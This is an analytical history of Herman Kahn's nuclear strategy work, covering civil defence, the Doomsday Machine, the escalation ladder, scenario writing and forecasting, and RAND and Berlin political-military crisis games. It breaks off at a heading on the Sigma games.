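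In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) proposed a programme costing about $500 million. In the version he gave Congress, $150 million would go on finding, labelling and supplying existing buildings that could protect people from fallout, and $100 million on radiation meters. Another $75 million would pay for evacuation, fire control and decontamination, including a part-time corps of 200,000 trained people. Most of the rest would go on research, so that the government could decide later whether to spend tens of billions on shelters. Kahn estimated that some inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives.

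The programme's value for money depends on the probability of war, which Kahn did not give. If there was a 1% chance of such a war while the equipment lasted, and Kahn was right about how many lives the programme would save, it would cost between $1,000 and $2,500 per expected life saved. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, it would cost 100 times as much per life. Kahn thought the possible gains were so large that he did not need to justify the cheap measures in detail.

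Distinguishing between degrees of disaster also changed what the armed forces might prepare for. Planners had tried to design air defences that would protect nearly everyone. They could do this only by making unrealistically optimistic assumptions, and when they saw this they were tempted to despair. Kahn thought a defence that stopped only some of the bombers was worth having. He also wanted forces that would still be usable on the second and third days of a war, when a government might spare the enemy's remaining cities in order to negotiate.

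An acquaintance, W. W. Marseille, told Kahn that he had this backwards, because the psychological resistance he hoped to overcome was the reason the country had no realistic civil defence. Kahn replied that, to his surprise, people who had started thinking about limiting the damage accepted points about deterrence that they had not taken seriously before. He based this on his own experience with audiences, who may have differed from the officials least willing to listen.

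### The Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn also took the belief in mutual annihilation to its logical conclusion by imagining a machine in which a computer deep underground would monitor sensors all over the United States. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, it would set off a device that killed everyone on Earth.

According to John Wohlstetter, Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine meets most of these criteria. The threat would be extremely frightening, and an enemy could not hope that an American president would back down, because no president would be involved. But nobody could control the machine once an attack or a fault had triggered it.

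In an invented example, ordinary nuclear forces have a 1% chance each year of failing to prevent a war that would kill 50 million people. The expected loss is 500,000 deaths a year. A Doomsday Machine that was ten times as reliable would have a 0.1% chance of failing each year, but a failure would kill all 3 billion people then alive. Its expected loss would be 3 million deaths a year, six times as many.

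Kahn found that nearly everyone rejected the machine, apart from some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible. His argument depended on this reaction, because anyone who rejects the machine accepts that a deterrent should be judged partly by what happens if it fails. The same test applies to a policy of leaving both countries' cities unprotected so that neither dares to attack. Kahn described a variant of the machine for that policy, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically bring about the destruction of both countries if it failed to deter a direct attack. A government could also program a machine to respond to lesser provocations, but then even its allies would have reason to fear it.

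The comparison is somewhat unfair to supporters of mutual deterrence. A president with ordinary missiles can still decide not to fire them, and many people would survive a war between two countries that had no doomsday device. But Kahn had shown that a more terrible threat can make a policy worse even when it makes war less likely.

### Kahn's defence of thinking about nuclear war

*In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962), an extract from the book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, replies to three objections. Some people held that nobody should study nuclear war in rational detail. Others wanted to leave the subject to the military, or at least to the government, working in secret. A third group accepted that outsiders might study it but did not want the public to see the results.

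People who objected to any detailed study of nuclear war feared that it would make planners callous. Kahn admitted that such work required "an unpleasant degree of detachment", but he compared the analyst to a surgeon, who should know that the patient matters but not be distracted by it. He pointed out that nobody shows a surgeon pictures of the patient's wife and children during an operation, and that a surgical textbook does not call a tumour deplorable. He was also impatient with complaints about RAND's icy rationality, and asked whether his critics would prefer "a warm, human error".

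The comparison with a surgeon is a good defence of the analyst's tone but a weaker defence of the analyst's influence. A surgeon treats a disease the patient already has, whereas a study of nuclear war may affect whether the war happens.

Other people thought rational study was useless because leaders in a crisis would be irrational. Kahn replied that an engineer can use rational methods to design a safety system for an asylum, provided the design accounts for the inmates' irrationality.

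Kahn accepted that people need not always think about terrible things. Everyone will die, he wrote, and it is good that few of us dwell on it. But avoidance goes too far when it increases the danger, as when someone too frightened to think about an illness goes without treatment. He also warned against assuming that the worst is inevitable, because people who do so may neglect preparations that seem useless, and may be drawn towards starting a preventive war or giving in to an adversary's demands. Fatalism can therefore do as much harm as avoidance. In *Some Problems in the Near Future* (Kahn, 1962), he predicted that citizens who faced constant nuclear danger would either avoid thinking about it or become fatalistic.

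One objector to public discussion of nuclear war asked Kahn to imagine a parent who can save only one of two children from a burning building. The parent would decide on the spur of the moment, so agonising beforehand would not help, and doing it in front of the children would be cruel. Kahn answered that a country's options in a crisis depend heavily on what it has prepared. He added that voters have to decide when experts disagree, that people outside government may have useful ideas, and that unclassified figures are often close enough to the secret ones for a sensible debate. He thought the objections to public discussion were wrong, though he allowed that they might be right.

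He had sounded less sure three years earlier, when he told Congress that he would like to restrict the initial discussion to about 10,000 people if possible, so that experts could settle their technical disputes before these reached the headlines. When a congressman pressed him, he said that such a restriction was not completely possible in a free society, or even desirable. But he wanted the government to publish its wartime radiation limits in peacetime, because people would suspect that limits announced during a crisis were whatever the government had been forced to accept.

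### The case against Kahn

The mathematician James Newman, reviewing *On Thermonuclear War* in *Scientific American* in 1961, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". He found it hard to believe that anyone could think or write as Kahn did. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made a similar criticism through parody. A general in the film, with a folder in front of him that lists deaths in millions, urges the president to choose between two "regrettable, but nevertheless, distinguishable" postwar environments.

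Kahn could dismiss some of this as the squeamishness he had complained about. The argument that calm estimates make war more likely is much harder to dismiss. A president who believes war means annihilation will do almost anything to avoid it. If his advisers tell him the country would lose 20 million people and recover in ten years, he may stand firm in a crisis where he would otherwise have compromised. Kahn did not deny this. He told Congress that civil defence would make a strong foreign policy more "rational" by reducing the immediate risks, and one of the two benefits RAND hoped for in 1958 was greater freedom of action in peacetime.

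Kahn and these critics agreed that preparations might make American leaders bolder. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to become more cautious, but the critics feared that both sides would take more risks, and that Soviet leaders might see an evacuation of American cities as the prelude to an attack. Kahn acknowledged that a crash programme of civil defence might lead the Soviet Union to strike immediately. If preparations cut the deaths in a war from 40 million to 20 million but more than doubled the chance of war, the expected number of deaths would rise. The table of postwar states contains no probabilities, so it cannot show whether preparations would reduce expected deaths.

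*Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, objected to the missing probabilities for another reason. It argued that Kahn gave no grounds for thinking his imagined wars likely, yet wanted the country to devote endless resources and emotional energy to preparing for everything. "Endless" is unfair, since Kahn's proposal was for $500 million and left the expensive decisions for later. But the essay identifies a real weakness, because someone who only has to show that a disaster is possible and enormous can justify almost any precaution.

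### What the estimates left out

Later official work supported Kahn on the variety of possible outcomes. Lowry (1966), in *The Postattack Population of the United States*, simulated five attacks under different assumptions and got death tolls from 2% to 62% of the population. Kahn's estimates of recovery time are much more doubtful. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation but concluded that history did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the US Senate, was more cautious. It found no reliable way to calculate where shortages of particular goods would hold up the rest of the economy, or how different kinds of damage would make one another worse. At Hiroshima, for example, the blast destroyed the fire stations, so nobody could control the fires.

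According to the same study, organisation would be the most serious problem for survivors of a large attack. People are reluctant to go to work if looters may empty their homes, and they need some form of payment they trust. Kahn's B country might have had enough workers and factories to rebuild the cities, but it would also have needed a government able to coordinate them.

The largest omission from Kahn's estimates was the effect on climate. Kahn's own institute had recognised the possibility by 1965, when Ayres's *Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* listed changes in weather or climate among the effects that could cover large areas. In December 1983, five months after Kahn's death, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the paper that made "nuclear winter" famous. They calculated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons could block most sunlight and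 cool land to between −15 and −25°C.

Later models generally predict less extreme cooling, but it could last for years and ruin harvests. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Researchers dispute how much soot would rise that high. In a 2018 study, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the planet significantly.

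If the higher estimates are roughly right, Kahn's recovery times for a large war are far too short. He expected world agriculture to adapt to fallout, with the United States growing more meat and feed crops and Argentina more dairy products. American farmers could not make that adjustment if their crops failed for several years. Kahn's case for studying the subject still holds, because scientists discovered nuclear winter by making the kind of detailed calculations that people had criticised him for. Schell (1982), who argued in *The Fate of the Earth* for abolishing nuclear weapons, also thought that people should learn what a nuclear holocaust was before discussing it.

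### What happened to US civil defence

The United States adopted some of the cheap measures Kahn wanted. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million for civil defence, mainly to find and mark fallout shelters in existing buildings and stock them with supplies. This shelter programme closely resembles the largest item in Kahn's budget. Kahn may have helped make the idea respectable, but the Berlin crisis probably explains why Kennedy acted when he did.

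The government never built blast shelters for most of the population, and it repeatedly moved responsibility for civil defence from one body to another. *Our Missing Shield*, a history of the programme, traces these moves from an independent agency in 1950 to a new office in 1958, the Department of Defense in 1961, the Army in 1964 and another defence agency in 1972. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a seven-year programme costing $4.2 billion, largely for evacuating cities, but Congress provided much less. Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1994.

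## Kahn's written scenarios and escalation ladder

Kahn's table of postwar states did not explain how a nuclear war might start, or why it would stop after 20 million deaths instead of 160 million. He examined those questions by writing scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces planners' use of scenarios to Kahn and his RAND colleagues in the 1950s. According to Millett, Kahn described several paths to war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could have very different outcomes.

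### Kahn's method

An essay on the Hudson Institute's website defines a scenario as hypothetical events that could lead "plausibly" to the situation the writer has in mind. The writer first chooses a situation worth examining, such as a war over Berlin. The story has to start from a reasonable version of the present and proceed one event at a time, with each government behaving as the officials reading the story would expect. The writer marks a branching point wherever a leader faces a critical choice, and can later go back and work out what would follow from the other choices. A group can also use the story as the basis for a discussion.

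In another essay on the Hudson Institute's site, Kahn wrote that an analyst can also begin with an outcome, such as a world government, and ask what might bring it about. He usually preferred to work forward from present trends, but he thought an analyst working backward could justifiably include some implausible steps if the outcome was unlikely and extremely important.

The essay with the definition appears online without a printed source. It most probably comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), which Kahn wrote with his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener. That book has a section called "The Use of Scenarios", and Toffler reprinted a piece with the same title in *The Futurists* (1972), crediting it to *The Year 2000*. The method is older than this definition, since Kahn had already discussed scenarios in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962).

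### An example: the destruction of New York

In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described asking audiences what President Johnson would do if a Soviet strike obliterated New York City. In a passage that John Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn reported that almost nobody now expected Johnson to launch an all-out attack, and that the overwhelming majority wanted him to use the hotline to Moscow. Kahn thought that five years earlier even expert audiences would have chosen a massive response without contacting Moscow or investigating. He credited the change to serious and fictional discussions of nuclear war. His comparison is partly guesswork, and no audience in 1960 could have suggested the hotline, because the two governments only set it up in 1963.

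Kahn asks only about the president's first decision, but his method can also be applied to what follows. If Johnson fired everything at once, the Soviet commanders whose missiles survived would have no reason left to spare other American cities, and the war would probably end near the bottom of Kahn's table.

Suppose instead that Johnson calls Moscow and the Soviet leader says that an officer launched the missile without orders. Even if Johnson believes him, both countries have put their forces on full alert and neither wants to stand down first. Schelling had foreseen this difficulty in 1960 and suggested that the two sides work out in advance how they might stand down together, and that each might temporarily let the other's observers watch.

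If the Soviet leader admits that he ordered the attack, Johnson could destroy one Soviet city and offer to stop there. Moscow would then have to accept the exchange or destroy a second American city. Johnson could also decide not to retaliate against a city. Kahn thought that a president whose anger had cooled would see that revenge could not undo the damage.

Every branch except the all-out attack depends on preparations. Johnson needs a working line to Moscow, missiles that will survive while he investigates, and a way to give his forces orders more complicated than a simple command to attack.

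### Seven uses of scenarios

Kahn and Wiener listed seven uses for scenarios. The first was to draw attention to a wider range of possibilities, and so weaken what they called "carry-over" thinking. A planner in 1967 could know that the year 2000 would be different from 1965 and still assume, on any particular question, that the alliances and weapons of 1965 would still be there. This is harder to assume when writing out what happens in 1985 and why. Scenarios also dramatise the possibilities they describe, although Kahn and Wiener admitted that a scenario may do nothing for the possibilities it leaves out.

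Writing a scenario also forces the analyst to deal with details. Analysts can discuss a war in Europe in the abstract without considering who gives the order to fire and what he has just heard. Because there are countless possible sets of details and none seems especially worth studying, they tend to study none. Kahn and Wiener thought that looking closely at even a few arbitrary cases would help. The details also show how military, political and psychological pressures affect one another. In the New York example, much depends on whether Johnson trusts the man on the other end of the line.

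The other three uses of scenarios provide examples when real ones are too few or too complicated. A writer can illustrate a principle with a simpler case than any real crisis, or imagine a real crisis, such as Suez or Berlin, with a different outcome. Scenarios can also serve as artificial "case histories", which were particularly important for nuclear war because Kahn considered it so far from experience that historical analogies were of little help.

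Invented cases cannot replace real ones as evidence. A historian studying the outbreak of war in 1914 may find that leaders behaved in ways no theory predicted, whereas the leaders in a scenario do whatever its author makes them do. If the Soviet government backs down in a scenario after an American show of force, we learn only that the author thinks it might. Scenarios are much better at exposing gaps in plans. A scenario in which the president needs to call Moscow, for example, can reveal that he has no means of doing so, which is a gap in American preparations however the Soviet government would behave.

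### The escalation ladder

In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn wrote about escalation as though it would probably be uncontrollable. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* suggests that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 changed his mind, because the two governments had managed a nuclear confrontation step by step. In *On Escalation*, he described a typical escalation as a competition in taking risks, which either side could usually win by increasing its effort if the other did not match it. Kahn thought governments hold back mainly because they fear the other side's reaction, and much less because of the burden of the increase itself.

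Kahn arranged the possible steps of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) described the ladder as running from an "ostensible crisis" to a "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal to cause as much destruction as possible. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. The table follows *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a reproduction of the list on the fan site Baloogan Campaign Wiki.

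| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Example | What changes on entering the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Solemn declarations | A dispute starts to raise fears of escalation |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Mobilising troops | Governments risk a crisis that could get out of control |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war | Many people believe nuclear war may really happen |
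| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Nuclear strikes in a local war | Governments openly use nuclear weapons |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Destroying a dam | One side attacks the other's homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacking missile bases | The two countries fight an all-out war but try to spare civilians |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Trading cities, spasm war | Cities become targets |

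Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator". For example, Soviet troops might block the roads to Berlin. The United States mobilises (rung 6), tanks confront one another (rung 9), and fighting breaks out (rung 12). A nuclear weapon then explodes, and nobody can tell whether someone fired it on purpose. Kahn called this "barely nuclear war" and put it on rung 15. A president who thinks that the only remaining choices are surrender and spasm war may pick one of them in a panic. The ladder lists many other choices, including an ultimatum, a worldwide blockade, and a nuclear explosion over an empty desert. It also prompts the analyst to ask at each rung why the crisis would continue upwards instead of stopping there. In Kahn's words, there were "many relatively continuous paths" from a minor crisis to all-out war, and no country was bound to follow any of them to the end.

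The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counted "almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons" after rung 15. Several of those rungs are evacuations or declarations, and without them the number is closer to twenty. Even so, few people had distinguished more than two or three.

The order of the rungs is debatable. Destroying New York alone would count as an "exemplary attack on population", on rung 29, below attacks on military bases that might kill far fewer people. Kahn conceded that in the mid-1960s such an attack would probably belong much higher. He did not want planners to treat the ladder as a rigid template, as Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) points out. He also suggested picturing a department store lift, which leaders could leave at any of seven floors to choose among the options there.

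Kahn thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was the clearest limit available once a war had begun. Two or three uses would weaken it so much that it might no longer restrain anyone in an important dispute. He therefore thought escalation was more likely to get out of control after a second or third use than after the first.

All of this requires leaders to stay calm and interpret one another correctly. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticised Kahn and other Cold War writers on escalation for relying heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce after the first nuclear explosion. The two sides also need to recognise the same thresholds. An American general may intend a missile aimed at a desert as a signal, but Soviet radar operators would see only a missile coming towards them. Kahn acknowledged that the American policy of sparing cities except in reprisal was neither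 widely understood nor very firmly held, even in the United States. According to *The New Calculus of Escalation*, the thresholds may be harder to recognise today because cyberattacks and other new military technologies blur them. Kahn's ladder is useful for finding options that planners have missed, but it is poor evidence that a real war would stop at any particular rung.

### Schelling's review of novels about accidental war

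Kahn required a scenario to be plausible but gave little guidance on how to judge plausibility. Schelling gave more in his 1960 review of three novels, an article that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted. He complained that novelists had been more explicit in public than analysts about how an accidental war might start.

In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, someone unknown bombs Tel Aviv, and after further confusion bombs fall on Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Shute could keep the account sketchy because the war is already over when the reader learns this. Pat Frank gave more attention to motives in *Alas, Babylon*, where the Soviet leaders expect to lose their supposed advantage if they wait. A rocket also misses its target and hits the Syrian port of Latakia, but Frank only hints that this accident helped cause the war.

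Schelling much preferred Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, which Stanley Kubrick later turned into *Dr. Strangelove*. In the novel, a general in Strategic Air Command believes that war is inevitable and tries to commit the United States to starting it. Schelling admired Bryant for making the problem hard, as a good mystery writer does, by having the general get round a system designed to stop him. Schelling did not care whether the real command had the weaknesses the general exploits. He also thought the bargaining between the two governments at the end, though less plausible in its details, was a unique study of how a war might still be averted at the last minute.

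Schelling's main objection to most talk of accidental war was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen leads to war only if a leader responds by attacking. To test a path to war, an analyst should therefore find each decision along it and ask what the leader knows, how long he has to decide, and what he expects to happen if he waits.

Some simple algebra, which is not Schelling's, shows why the last question matters so much. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability q that the enemy is about to attack. If he strikes first, his country will lose F people, and if the enemy strikes first it will lose S. Waiting costs nothing if no attack is coming. He expects to lose qS people by waiting and F by striking, so striking looks better to him when:

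q > F/S

If striking first would cut a leader's losses from 80 million to 40 million, he will strike once he thinks an attack is more than 50% likely. If it would cut them only to 76 million, he needs to be more than 95% sure. A false alarm might raise his estimate above 50%, but much less easily above 95%.

Schelling concluded that forces that can survive a surprise attack make accidental war less likely, because neither side has to hurry. He accepted for the sake of argument that keeping bombers in the air causes more accidents. But it also lets a president wait to find out what has happened, so a force may have more accidents and still be less likely to start an accidental war. RAND's earlier study of accidental explosions could not have shown this, because it did not examine what would happen after an explosion.

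We can use the test to find a step that makes no sense, but not to estimate how probable the whole path is. Schelling noted that Bryant's general needs "a few lucky breaks". If he needs four, and each has an independent 1 in 5 chance, the plot works about once in 600 attempts.

### Surprise-free projections

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener extended the method from military crises to the future of the whole world. They began with a "surprise-free" projection, which continues existing trends without any event they would find startling. *Hudson Standard World #1*, a later Hudson Institute paper, describes such a projection as "largely business-as-usual".

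The book identified 13 long-term trends, including the growth of science, industry, cities and the capacity for mass destruction. Kahn and Wiener used these trends to build a "standard world", with projections of population and income. Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow* reported that Americans in this world would have a median family income of $21,000 and a four-day working week. Kahn and Wiener then changed the standard world to produce eight "canonical variations". In two, countries were more closely integrated, in three they were more inward-looking, and in three there was greater disarray. Short scenarios described how some of the variations might come about, for example through the collapse of NATO or a nuclear exchange.

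Such a baseline is useful because it makes the authors state what they expect, so they can see which changes would matter. But readers can easily mistake it for the most likely future. If each of the 13 trends had a 90% chance of continuing, independently of the others, all 13 would continue only about 25% of the time. The real trends are connected, which would probably raise the figure, but a future without surprises would still be far less likely than the continuation of any one trend.

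Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but they listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the items accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Kahn and Wiener were right about the widespread use of computers in business but wrong about months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

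Muehlhauser also inferred how confident Kahn and Wiener were from their second list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of between 1 in 6 and 5 in 6. This implies that they considered those on the main list more than 83% likely. Many of the items are vague, and no other experts made forecasts for comparison, but if this reading is right, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They made forecasts despite their disclaimer, which only made those forecasts harder to check.

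### Two objections to scenarios

*The Year 2000* responds to the criticism that only a paranoid person could invent so many plots and provocations for political and military scenarios. Kahn and Wiener replied that such events happen in the real world, and that a planner's job is to be interested in how things can go wrong. They admitted that a particular scenario might be paranoid, and recommended judging each one by its plausibility. They added that a realistic scenario may need to include a somewhat paranoid leader.

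This answers the insult about planners' personalities well, but the criticism also applies to the scenarios as a set. Suppose an office writes 50 plausible scenarios and the Soviet Union launches a surprise attack in every one. Each could pass Kahn and Wiener's test, yet an official who read them all might come to see Soviet leaders as far more aggressive than they were. To avoid this, the office would also have to write scenarios in which the same alarming move has an innocent explanation.

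Other critics said that scenarios could be so unrealistic that they were misleading and therefore dangerous. Kahn and Wiener replied that scenarios are not predictions, and asked how anyone could be sure that a story did not fit a future nobody had seen. They thought that people should criticise particular scenarios rather than the method. They wrote that even an unrealistic scenario could help a discussion by letting people point out that it was unrealistic.

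Kahn and Wiener were right that one bad scenario does not discredit the others. Their argument that the future is unknown is weaker, because it could be used to defend any story, including one in which Albania conquers the Soviet Union. Calling a story hypothetical also does not control how people use it, since an official may remember the plot and forget the disclaimer. Psychologists have also found that adding detail can make an event seem more probable. Kahn and Wiener's last point holds only if someone present knows enough to object.

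### Whether a scenario needs a probability

Kahn wanted scenarios to be plausible but warned analysts not to limit themselves to the most probable events. He and Wiener wrote that many things in history seem plausible only because they happened. Kahn also doubted that the probabilities meant much. In the Hudson Institute's other essay, he contrasted a throw of fair dice with a situation in which the observer does not know how many dice there are. In the second case, he thought, a probability may describe only the beliefs of the person who states it.

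Millett lists further reasons planners have given for leaving out probabilities. Numbers look more precise than they are, and they encourage managers to prepare only for the most likely scenario. Teams can often agree that a story is plausible but rarely agree on how probable it is. Some planners, including those who followed the oil company Shell in adopting the method, therefore treat all their scenarios as equally likely. But this is itself a judgement about probability, and usually a strange one, because it gives each of three scenarios a one-third chance only because someone happened to write three.

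Some of Kahn's former RAND colleagues developed a method that does use probabilities, called cross-impact analysis. In the version Millett used at the Battelle research institute, experts choose up to 24 factors relevant to a question and give each factor two to four possible outcomes. They estimate the probability of every outcome and how much each would raise or lower the probabilities of the others. A computer uses these estimates to find combinations of outcomes that fit together, and ranks them by how often each comes up. Nobody could do this by hand, because 24 factors with three outcomes each have about 280 billion combinations.

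Millett argues that assigning probabilities makes people explain their assumptions and look at likely futures they dislike, because managers who supposedly treat all scenarios equally tend to favour the ones that suit them. He bases this on more than 100 projects, but he ran a business selling such analysis and does not compare its results with those of ordinary scenarios. The computer's ranking is also only as good as the experts' estimates, and it leaves out any surprise that nobody listed as a factor.

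Kahn's claim is correct when planners are looking for gaps. The New York scenario shows why a president needs a hotline even if that exact attack is extremely improbable, because many other crises would require one too. Suppose such a crisis could begin in 20 independent ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year. The chance that at least one occurs is about 2% a year, or about 33% over 20 years. A planner who rejected each scenario as improbable would never install a hotline.

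The claim fails when planners have to divide a budget, because expected loss depends on probability as well as harm, and they cannot tell from two equally vivid stories which disaster is more likely. Planners could use a rough range of probabilities, and they should say how unsure they are. If they refuse to estimate at all, they will probably fund whichever disaster is described more persuasively.

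## Political-military crisis games, 1954 to 1983

A crisis game can surprise its players, unlike a written scenario. RAND's social scientists began playing such games in 1955. Over the next three decades, American officials used them to rehearse a confrontation over Berlin, the bombing of North Vietnam and a nuclear war in Europe.

### Two Cold War Games at RAND

RAND developed two games in the mid-1950s, both called the Cold War Game. RAND's mathematicians built the first, hoping to test strategies with it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes the game's imaginary world of 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities. Players traded, formed alliances, paid for sabotage and fought, and fixed formulas determined the results. In a first attack with hydrogen bombs, for instance, the target lost 50% of its capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its armed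 forces. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted experts to use their judgement when building the model but not when playing. He compared a player to an analogue computer, which receives stimuli and produces decisions.

Players of this game were quick to use nuclear weapons. In one early version, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other almost at once, and the player in charge of an invented Middle East then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

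Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and their colleagues in RAND's Social Science Division thought the political model was absurd. They believed that culture, psychology and emotion drove international politics, and that nobody could express these as quantities. They also pointed out that the mathematicians still relied on human judgement but had hidden it in the formulas, where players could not question it. Helmer replied that he had never aimed for realism in the details.

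The social scientists designed their own game in response. Both games had human players, but they gave those players very different jobs.

| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| What players ran | Centres of power that jointly managed 19 countries | Individual governments or a group of allies |
| What they could do | Only what the rules listed | Anything their government could really do |
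| Who decided the consequences | Formulas | Referees and "nature" players |
| What they knew about other players' moves | Nearly everything | What the referees passed on |
| Nuclear war | More than once | Never, in four rounds |

### How the social scientists' game worked

Goldhamer outlined the game in 1954, and the division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each and mainly tested the rules. In the third, a dozen RAND staff spent about half their time on the game for four weeks. The fourth took up most of April 1956 and included three senior diplomats from the State Department. Teams of three played the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Speier and the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall were two of the three referees, and Herman Kahn was available to answer questions about physics.

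A team made a move by writing down what its government would do, on what date, and which other players should find out. It could add its reasons and what it expected to happen. The referees then checked whether the government could make the move. They would object if it broke the country's laws or required a weapon the country did not have, although the team could argue with them. After accepting a move, the referees told the other teams about it, sometimes incompletely or inaccurately, and gave them time to respond. The "nature" players introduced events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader. The referees could also return to an earlier move and have the teams play on from a different choice.

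The Soviet and European teams tried to do what they thought their governments would do. The American team could follow whatever strategy it considered best, even one that domestic politics would have ruled out, because RAND wanted to try out a wide range of policies. After the game everyone discussed the moves and evaluated the strategies. Goldhamer expected many of the most useful results to come from discussion, so he accepted a slow game to leave time for it.

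### What the players learned

The Soviet team caused the most trouble for NATO by behaving peacefully, modernising its forces but avoiding dramatic aggression. The European players then refused to spend heavily on defence until somebody convinced them that the new weapons and tactics made sense, and they worried more and more about how many Europeans an atomic war would kill. The French team, whose government kept changing, exasperated the Americans. A written study of the Soviet threat could easily have concentrated on an invasion and missed all this. The allied teams' arguments also led to an analysis of when the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe, which the organisers considered one of the game's most useful results.

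Players also acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility" for such decisions, according to W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist. Players who had called for bold policies in lectures and articles became as cautious as the officials they had criticised. After a later game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one student, a staunch Democrat, said that for the first time he sympathised with John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state.

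Emery argues that players in the social scientists' game never used nuclear weapons because its realism engaged their emotions and moral intuitions. This may be true, but comparing the two games is a poor way to show it because they differed in many other ways. There were also only four rounds. If half of all such games ended in nuclear war, four in a row would still avoid it about 6% of the time, and if a quarter did, about 32% of the time. The surviving records contain no explicit moral arguments, so the players' moral intuitions are Emery's inference.

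Emery also discusses a larger study by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who examined 26 games played between 1958 and 1972 in a series that grew out of RAND's. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games, when American troops faced serious defeat. Pauly found that deterrence, practicality and concern for reputation explained the players' restraint better than ethical objections did.

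Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, recommended the games for education, for finding new research questions, and for testing strategies before they are used. The experience at RAND supports the first two uses much more than the third, because a strategy that fails against three colleagues in a game might still work against the Soviet government.

### Schelling's Berlin games

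In August 1961 East Germany closed the border around West Berlin and began building the Berlin Wall. Nine days later the assistant secretary of defence, Paul Nitze, invited officials to spend a weekend playing out the crisis. Nitze (1961), in *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, warned that news of the exercise could be very damaging, so the organisers called it a conference on NATO's long-range planning. Schelling was to run it. The proposed participants included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard. Some may not have taken part, but the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming*, an interview with the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, names Kissinger as a player. The Hoover Institution's archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) dates the first game to 8 to 11 September and a second, at Camp David, to 29 September to 1 October.

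A Red team of about four people played the Soviet government, and a Blue team of the same size played the American one. The game began with a military step imminent or already under way. At each session, both teams wrote down what they would do next, what they expected the other side to do, and how they would respond. A control team then worked out where the two plans would lead. For example, if Blue sent a column of trucks towards Berlin with orders to keep moving, and Red told East German troops to block the road but not to shoot first, the control team could begin the next session with the trucks stopped at a roadblock. It gave each team a separate account of the situation, since neither government would know everything.

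The control team also played every other country and invented accidents, to keep the crisis moving and to stop it from spreading in too many directions. After four sessions, the teams read each other's plans and separately assessed how the crisis would probably have ended. They discussed the exercise together in the last session.

According to Schneider, the September game ended close to where it had started, with some conventional fighting but no nuclear war, and both teams thought they had won. A participant in the crisis games of the early 1960s told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that bringing players to the brink of nuclear war was harder than he had expected. The organisers of his first game had set out to study what would happen at Strategic Air Command's headquarters, but over many games hardly anything ever happened there. Control teams gave players false information to provoke them,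 but this rarely worked.

He thought there were two main reasons. American officials were too cautious to do anything in a game that they would consider reckless in real life, and they expected Soviet leaders to be cautious too. The players also treated any fighting between American and Soviet soldiers as an extremely serious step, so Red would rather use East German troops.

On a more practical level, players found that speed often mattered more than numbers. A platoon available within a day could do the work of a larger unit that arrived later. Another game tested a NATO plan that divided a crisis into three stages, with responses agreed for each. The players ended up arguing about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. Governments could similarly disagree about which rung of Kahn's escalation ladder they were on.

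Schneider says officials drew on their experience at Camp David during the Cuban missile crisis a year later. This is plausible, but some of the lessons could have misled them. Americans had played the Soviet side, so the games showed how Americans thought Soviet leaders would behave. An official who concluded that nuclear war was hard to start might have become complacent about the risk that Soviet officers or an accident could start one during a crisis.

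### The Sigma games and the bombing of North Vietnam

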